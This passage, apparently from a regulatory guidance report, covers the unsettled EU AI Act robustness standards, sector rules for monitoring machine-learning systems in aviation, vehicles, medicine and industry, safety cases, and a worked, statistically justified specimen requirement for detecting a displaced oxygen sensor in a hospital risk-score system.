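This exemption could discourage suppliers from repairing old models. If retraining the hospital's model after the change in sepsis treatment counted as a significant design change, the model would come under the Act. The hospital should ask its supplier in advance how it would treat such an update.

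The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some duties where product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The limits could apply to duties in Articles 12, 15 and 19 but not to the deployer's duties in Article 26, so the hospital's monitoring duty would remain.

### Where the robustness standard went

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards in ten areas, including robustness, accuracy, logging, datasets and cybersecurity. Their joint committee originally planned to cover several of these in a two-part "AI trustworthiness framework", numbered 18229. An older list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, gives the subjects of Part 1 as logging, transparency and human oversight, and those of Part 2 as accuracy and robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page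 begun in May 2025 by DIN, the German standards institute, gives the same subjects for Part 2.

The committee has since divided the work into five parts. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed Part 1 as logging, Part 2 as transparency and Part 3 as human oversight, and no longer mentioned accuracy or robustness. On 4 August 2026, DIN opened projects for Part 4, "Accuracy", and Part 5, "Robustness". Neither project page listed a draft.

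Much of the confusion comes from a later DIN catalogue page, which still calls Part 2 "Accuracy and robustness" and offers a draft under that name, dated January 2027. But the abstract on that page describes requirements for transparency. The page has the same work item number as the 2025 project, so DIN seems to have updated the abstract and kept the old title. The draft is therefore probably about transparency rather than robustness.

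In early December 2026, the robustness standard was therefore a recently opened project, and no harmonised version was in force. The table gives the latest recorded status of the related documents.

| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | published and cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | draft sent out for comment, May 2026 |
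| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | draft sent out for comment, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | in development, July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | in development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy | 18229-4 | project opened, August 2026 |
| Robustness | 18229-5 | project opened, August 2026 |

The letters "prEN" mark a draft, which becomes an EN when the organisations publish it. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin of 2 December, reports that EN 18286 was the first standard the Commission cited for the Act. Providers who follow it are presumed to meet Article 17, on quality management, which requires procedures for post-market monitoring, among other things. A provider's well-documented monitoring procedure could therefore meet the standard even if its monitor misses half of all faults.

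EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the robustness standard might take. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that its enquiry (the consultation on the draft) would start within weeks. EN 18286 was published by July 2026 and cited by the end of November, so the steps from enquiry to citation took about a year. At the same pace, a robustness draft would have to enter its enquiry by about December 2026 to be cited before the duties start in December 2027. Earlier work on the old Part 2 may shorten the drafting, but not these later steps.

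The same announcement describes an exceptional shortcut for AI standards. If the enquiry has a positive outcome, the organisations skip the final vote, publish the standard and defer comments to the next version. This saves time, but the first version could keep a weakness that reviewers had already pointed out.

### What the other drafts cover

The cybersecurity draft is the most relevant to run-time checks. According to its abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it will cover measures to detect inputs designed to make a model err, where appropriate, and give objective criteria for deciding whether a measure achieves its security goal. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, lists a publication date of 12 January 2027 but still marks the document as unpublished. The enquiry began more than eight months after its due date in the same entry, so the hospital should treat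 the January date as a plan.

The Omnibus gives some providers another way to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. If a system falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets that Act's relevant conditions, authorities treat it as meeting those requirements. The Omnibus creates no such alternative for robustness.

The draft standard prEN 18284 covers the quality and governance of datasets. The corresponding legal requirement, Article 10, applies to the data that developers use for training, validation and testing. Good training data give the hospital better reference data, but they do not protect it against a thermometer that breaks next year. The logging standard could help staff reconstruct what happened, although a log entry alone does not block a bad score.

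Several international standards also appear relevant from their titles. The ISO/IEC 24029 series concerns the robustness of neural networks. Its draft third part, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers a methodology for assessing robustness with statistical methods, which explore a wide range of possible inputs and can supplement other forms of assessment.

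An assessment of this kind could start with 1,000 patient records. Testers would change each record by the size of an ordinary sensor error and count how often the risk score moved by more than 0.1. This would measure how the model responds to small errors, but the hospital would still need a run-time check to detect a faulty sensor during a night shift.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for analytics and machine learning, and the 42119 series, still in development in July 2026, covers the testing of AI. DIN SPEC 92005 is a German specification on quantifying the uncertainty of machine-learning models. The titles alone do not show whether a document requires a run-time check or what rate the check must achieve. If a supplier claims conformity with one of these series, the hospital should ask for the part, the clause and the test result. Conformity with an international standard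 creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the European organisations adopt the standard and the Commission cites it.

### Guidance from Spain and the United States

Until harmonised standards exist, providers can use official guidance. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, has published a non-binding guide to the Act's robustness requirement. The guide is more demanding than the Act's wording. Under the guide, a high-risk system must be able to detect when it is operating outside the domain set by its intended purpose, and it must be ready to interrupt its operation in a controlled way if the provider cannot adequately guarantee robustness. Recital 75 of the Act mentions such an interruption only as an example.

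The guide also describes a test for a system that identifies false reports. Testers select equal numbers of true and false reports, then create variants by replacing 5% of the words at random with words from a general Spanish vocabulary. These small changes should not alter the classification, since the system might otherwise classify a true report as false because of one keyword. A hospital can apply similar invariance checks to its risk scores.

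The 5% is the share of words replaced, not a permitted error rate. The test also assumes that the new words leave the correct answer unchanged, but one of the ten words replaced in a 200-word report could be "not". Testers should therefore read a sample of the variants before they count changed answers as errors. According to the guide, this kind of test gives guarantees only for the examples tested.

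The version of AESIA's guide revised on 10 December 2025 names prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness. That reference is now out of date because the number belongs to the part on transparency. AESIA planned to update the guide after the adoption of the Omnibus.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a report on current monitoring practice for NIST, the US government's standards and measurement agency (NIST AI 800-4). It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers also reviewed papers that described monitoring in real use or advanced its methods. They started with 23 papers and reached 87 by following citations and adding material from the workshops. Two reviewers then sorted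 the participants' statements by theme.

The report distinguishes six kinds of monitoring:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, or whether the service runs consistently;
- human factors, such as whether people can understand the system;
- security against attacks and misuse;
- compliance with rules;
- large-scale effects on people.

Most of the hospital's checks, including its drift tests, fall under functionality. But if nurses ignore the alarms, that is a human-factors problem, which drift tests will not detect.

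Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and even shared terms are still at an early stage. They list drift detection as a challenge and monitoring frequency as an open question. Practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance on methods. The report documents these gaps and the experts' views but sets no requirements, so a hospital cannot cite it to justify a particular threshold.

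The report focuses on generative AI, such as the language model that drafts handover notes. Its conclusions apply less strongly to the hospital's risk score, because statistical tests for numerical data are much older. The report notes that automated monitoring of traditional machine learning is well established, but its tools cover only a small part of what more advanced systems need.

### One threshold for everyone, or limits for each use

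Since neither the law nor the guidance provides a number, a standard could set one. For example, it might require every monitor to catch 95% of unusual inputs with at most 5% false alarms. Authorities could easily enforce this rule, and buyers could compare products. The rule would also stop a supplier from choosing a weak threshold and calling it appropriate. A small hospital without a statistician might prefer a fixed minimum to a long justification that its staff cannot judge.

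*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where people use it, rather than being a fixed property of the system. The use, the data and the model all affect which tests make sense. The paper notes that the Commission's request for standards calls for a range of technical options that providers can assess in light of a system's purpose. But it finds that the planned standards, which cover all sectors, do not yet provide this detail.

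A 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day at the hospital but only two at a clinic with 40 daily records. Some missed faults also do more harm than others.

A uniform detection rate also means little without a fixed set of test inputs. The best detectors that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested missed few plant photographs but most mislabelled ones, so a supplier could pass or fail depending on the images used. A fixed test set would make results comparable, but suppliers could then fit their detectors to it, as Lee and Kang's experiments showed.

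These objections apply to a single number, but not to common rules for measurement. A general standard could require every provider to name the faults it tested for, report the misses, false alarms and number of trials for each, and explain the limits it chose. Standards for particular sectors could then set minimum detection rates for specific faults. *Lost in Vagueness* proposes a similar division into layers. Some simple rules could still apply in every sector, for example that software must never treat a missing reading as agreement between two sensors.

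Whoever sets the limits also decides how many undetected faults are acceptable, which is not only a technical question. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more openness in how the organisations develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Patients and nurses have an interest in these decisions but are unlikely to follow a standards committee's work.

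The Omnibus may lead to more specific standards. It requires the Commission to request documents that help companies comply with both the AI Act and product laws, including medical device laws. According to its recitals, these documents should build on the harmonised standards already cited for the Act. Detailed robustness limits for medical AI may therefore not be available until the general robustness standard is finished.

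## Sector rules and how to write a testable requirement

The AI Act and the general standards leave the detection rate to the provider. The main sector documents call for monitoring in use, but they too usually leave developers to choose a detection rate and defend it. The Act applies directly to medical devices, while for cars and aircraft it relies mainly on sector laws to introduce AI requirements (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

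### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment. Its main guidance on machine learning is a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, but it still matters to manufacturers because EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

Under one objective, the company seeking approval should provide a way to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does. Analysts should be able to establish the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, reconstruct the inputs and outputs around it, and follow longer-term trends. EASA's example is inputs that drift away from the original assumptions about operating conditions.

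Because a recording helps only after the event, the concept paper also calls for a system to monitor, while in use, whether its inputs stay within the range and distribution for which the developer has assured its performance. In the runway study, for example, the aircraft's distance from the runway could be outside the range, and an unusually dark image could be outside the distribution. An earlier report, *CoDANN II*, by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops AI for aircraft, has separate sections on out-of-distribution inputs and run-time monitoring.

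*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about its neural network. A manufacturer must therefore propose its own limits and persuade EASA that they are strict enough.

EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

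In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It adds advanced automation, which may run with no person present, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Neither proposal is binding. In a paper for a regulators' conference that September, EASA (2026) suggested questions that authorities could already ask, including how a company detects and manages data drift and declining performance after deployment.

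The corresponding industry standard is late. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019. It is writing one standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, on developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the same month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed a draft, now due on 31 December. Until the standard is published, suppliers can claim conformity only with a draft.

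### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, a voluntary standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when no part has failed, such as low sun hiding a pedestrian from a working camera. Manufacturers look for such conditions before release and keep looking for new ones once the vehicles are on the road. They must define criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard sets no single figure for all vehicles.

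ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, from training data to measures during operation. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 is the most relevant of the three to out-of-distribution inputs because it covers the limits of what a model learns from data.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires developers to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They must consider what happens when a vehicle leaves its operating conditions and define indicators that show whether the argument still holds in use. For example, if the argument assumes that the camera loses the lane markings at most once in 1,000 kilometres, the developer can count how often this happens. The standard lets the developer choose the limit.

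Even if a contract made all three documents binding, two manufacturers could follow them and choose different detection rates.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make to a model, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA's power to authorise such plans comes from a law.

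The supplier of the hospital's risk model might plan to retrain it whenever treatment changes, and promise to release a new version only if its AUROC on 10,000 recent admissions is at least 0.80 overall and at least 0.75 for patients over 80. These figures are illustrative, and the guidance does not supply any. Once such thresholds are part of an authorised plan, a version that misses them falls outside the plan. An assessor can therefore test each new version against them, although the plan mainly covers changes to the model, not faulty inputs.

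In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use. Its questions covered drift, sources of post-release data and the events that should trigger a response. The request creates no duties, so a supplier cannot claim to comply with it.

### Machinery and process plants

Engineers of machinery and chemical plants already work with numerical targets. IEC 61508, the general standard on functional safety, assigns each safety function an integrity level. A function that a plant rarely needs, such as closing a valve when pressure rises too high, must fail dangerously in fewer than 1 in 100 demands at level 2 and fewer than 1 in 1,000 at level 3.

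These targets apply to the whole function, not just to a check on a model. If a model estimates the pressure, failures of the sensor, the model, its run-time check and the valve all count towards the permitted 1 in 100. By the same arithmetic as for rare misses, supporting level 2 by testing alone would take about 300 trials without a failure, and level 3 would take about 3,000.

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to connect functional safety with AI, and its parts contain requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in development in 2025. A technical specification is voluntary and has less standing than a full international standard, so a plant operator should ask a supplier which part and publication date any claim of conformity refers to. European law on machinery is also changing. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) reports that the Omnibus carves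 out machinery, so the dates for other products may not apply to it.

The table compares the documents.

| Document | Force and latest recorded status | Monitoring in use | Who sets the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | guidance, 2024; third issue proposed June 2026 | inputs against operating conditions, in range and distribution | the applicant, subject to EASA's approval |
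| NPA 2025-07 | proposed specifications; EASA's response to comments pending, September 2026 | part of EASA's wider framework | not settled |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | draft standard, October 2026 | not settled | not settled |
| ISO 21448 | voluntary standard, 2022 | new hazards found on the road | the manufacturer |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | voluntary specification, 2024 | safety measures during operation | the manufacturer |
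| UL 4600 | voluntary standard | departures from operating conditions; safety indicators | the developer |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | non-binding guidance, 2024 | performance of changed models | the manufacturer, subject to FDA review |
| FDA request for comment | no force, 2025 | questions about drift and responses to it | nobody |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | voluntary specification, in development in 2025 | not settled | IEC 61508 has targets for whole safety functions |

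### Safety cases

If a standard gives no detection rate, a developer has to show why its own rate is good enough, usually in a safety case. According to the review by Hodge and colleagues at the University of York, developers start with the harm the whole system could do, work out how each component could contribute to it, and then give each component its own safety requirements.

For the hospital, the main claim might be that the risk score is safe enough for adult inpatients on general wards. It could rest on four smaller claims:

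- The model is accurate enough for such patients. The evidence is a test on last year's admissions.
- The software withholds scores that rely on a wrong oxygen reading. The evidence is a test of the check.
- Nurses still assess a patient whose score is missing. The evidence is a trial on two wards.
- The first three claims stay true as the hospital changes. The evidence comes from logs, drift tests and regular reviews.

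An assessor looks for weak steps in the argument. For instance, if the ward trial took place only during the day, the third claim has no support for nights, when fewer nurses are on duty. Someone independent of the developers must approve the case before the system goes into use, and the hospital must keep the case up to date. A log entry can show that an assumption has failed, and the argument may then no longer hold.

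### Where out-of-distribution detection supports the argument

Hodge and colleagues find uses for out-of-distribution detection at several stages. Before training, it can help show that the data cover the operating conditions and contain nothing from outside them. If a detector built on the hospital's training records flags most patients with kidney failure, the developers have probably collected too few records from such patients.

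During testing, the detector can help find groups for which the model is unreliable. Developers can then gather more data or narrow the operating conditions, for example by excluding patients on dialysis. The release test can also include how often the detector raises an alarm and how often it is right.

While the system is in use, the detector provides evidence that the assumptions still hold. The first claim in the hospital's safety case rests on last year's admissions, and it loses support if this year's patients differ. An alarm can trigger a fallback in the short term and a revision of the safety case later.

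The strength of this evidence depends on how engineers build the detector. The review distinguishes "filters", which are part of the model, from "wrappers", which are separate algorithms around it. A filter saves computation, but its performance depends closely on the model's. If the model never learned to recognise a group of patients, a filter that reads the same internal signals may overlook them too. An assessor should consider this possible common-cause failure before counting the detector as a second safeguard.

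Labeling errors in the training data can also weaken the evidence. The review cites a comparison of 20 detection methods, most of which did worse when some training examples were mislabeled. Many could not distinguish normal inputs that the model had misclassified from unusual inputs. The size of the effect was hard to predict, so the hospital would have to measure it on its own data.

### Where it cannot support the argument

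Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "out-of-distribution" as another word for "unsafe". In one of their examples, a robot that learned to avoid collisions under white ceilings may become very uncertain under black ones, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to the task.

A high detection rate does not prove that a system is safe either. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the hospital's records a day contain a wrong oxygen reading and a check misses five of them. If the model gives a misleading score for two of those five and nurses notice half of the misleading scores, one patient a day is at risk. If nurses noticed nine in ten, one patient would be at risk every five days. The check is the same in both cases, so an assessor also needs evidence about the model and the nurses.

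A detector also cannot repair a poor description of the system's purpose. The review calls the difference between what people want a system to do and what they write down the "semantic gap". If the hospital's operating conditions fail to exclude patients who receive only end-of-life care, those patients will appear in the training data, and even a perfect detector will accept them. The "feature gap" arises when two things differ greatly in meaning but look alike to a model. For example, a confused patient who is restless in bed and a healthy one who has just climbed the stairs may have the same pulse and blood pressure.

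According to the review, very few papers report how long their detectors take to run, and even fewer consider the worst case. An average of one second is of little use to a self-driving car if the detector occasionally takes ten. The review also finds that most methods have been tested only on small or medium-sized datasets and that fields other than image analysis lack standard benchmarks. A hospital that works with tables of vital signs can therefore learn little from published scores. Those scores may also be too high if the detector builds on a large pretrained model whose training data included the test inputs.

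### A specimen requirement

Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers replace phrases such as "a robust detector" with a stated false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate. A hospital also needs to specify what the check must detect, how quickly, and what happens next. The following example requirement covers an oxygen sensor that slips out of place on a patient's finger. All of its numbers are invented.

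| Element | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| Condition to detect | An adult inpatient on a general ward is connected to a heart monitor, and a displaced finger sensor reports an oxygen saturation at least 4 percentage points from the true value. |
| Test data for misses | 300 displacements, one for each of 300 consenting patients, using 60 sensors. At least 60 patients have an irregular heart rhythm. A second, correctly placed sensor gives the true value. Nobody has used these data to tune the check. |
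| Minimum detection rate | 95%, shown with 95% confidence. The check passes if it misses no more than 8 of the 300 displacements. "Could not compare" counts as a miss. |
| Highest false-alarm rate | 0.1% of correct readings, shown with 95% confidence. The check passes if it raises no more than 4 false alarms on 10,000 correct readings, each from a different patient. A nurse inspects the sensor after every alarm. |
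| Longest delay | 60 seconds after the first wrong reading reaches the hospital's software. A later alarm counts as a miss. |
| Required response | The software withholds the risk score and displays "No score: oxygen reading unreliable. Risk unknown. Measure again." If nobody has entered a new reading after 15 minutes, it alerts the nurse in charge. |
| Log entry | Patient, sensor, time, oxygen reading, both pulse readings, alarm threshold, software version, response, and time of the new reading. The hospital keeps the entry for two years. |
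| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the sensor model, the threshold or the software changes. |

The pass marks are stricter than the rates because a small sample can flatter a poor check. Catching 285 of 300 displacements would be exactly 95%, but a check that really catches only 94% would do at least that well in more than a quarter of such tests. If a check really catches 95%, it has only a 3.4% chance of missing eight or fewer:

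P(X ≤ 8) = Σₖ₌₀⁸ C(300, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.034.

If nine misses were permitted, the chance would be 6.5%, above the 5% that a 95% confidence level allows. The same calculation gives the limit of four false alarms in 10,000.

This protection puts the supplier at a disadvantage, because a check that really catches 97% of displacements meets the requirement but would fail the test more than half the time. A check would need a true detection rate of about 98.5% to pass about 96% of the time. If the hospital considers this unfair, it can test with more displacements, so that a 97% check would pass more often without the hospital accepting a weaker one.

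The elements also constrain each other. If readings on the ward arrive ten minutes apart, the 60-second limit rules out a check that waits for a second failed reading before raising an alarm, which makes the false-alarm limit harder to meet. A supplier who saw only one of these limits could meet it in a way that breaks the other.

### What an assessor can verify

Many contracts could contain a requirement that is harder to test than the specimen: "The system shall detect anomalous inputs." A supplier could claim to have met it by showing that the software rejects one Fahrenheit temperature, and a critic could dispute that claim by presenting one undetected fault. The assessor could not settle the dispute, because the requirement does not define "anomalous" or set an acceptable number of misses.

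| What the assessor wants to know | "Shall detect anomalous inputs" | The specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Was this input one that the check should have caught? | No agreed answer | Compare the reading with the second sensor |
| Does the check catch enough of them? | One success or one failure proves nothing | Count the misses among 300 displacements |
| Does it raise too many false alarms? | A check that flags every record complies | Count the false alarms on 10,000 correct readings |
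| Did the alarm come in time? | An alarm the next day complies | Compare the timestamps |
| Did the software respond correctly? | It need not respond at all | Inspect the screen and the log |
| Is the evidence still current? | No date or trigger for a new test | Compare the review date and software version |

The specimen still leaves several questions that testing cannot settle. An assessor can confirm that the check detects errors of 4 percentage points and that the message appears. But clinicians have to judge whether an error of 3 points could also harm a patient, and only a trial on the wards can show whether nurses measure again after the message appears. Patients who consent to a test may also be less ill than those who cannot, so the detection rate could be lower for the patients who most need the score.

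The requirement also covers only one fault. It doesn't cover patients without a heart monitor, swapped blood samples or a blood analyser that reads too high. Each fault that could do serious harm needs a separate requirement with its own test data and limits. The hospital should add up the false alarms permitted under all the requirements before it signs the contract. At 20,000 records a day, one check with a permitted false-alarm rate of 0.1% could produce up to 20 false alarms a day, and 30 such checks could produce up to 600.
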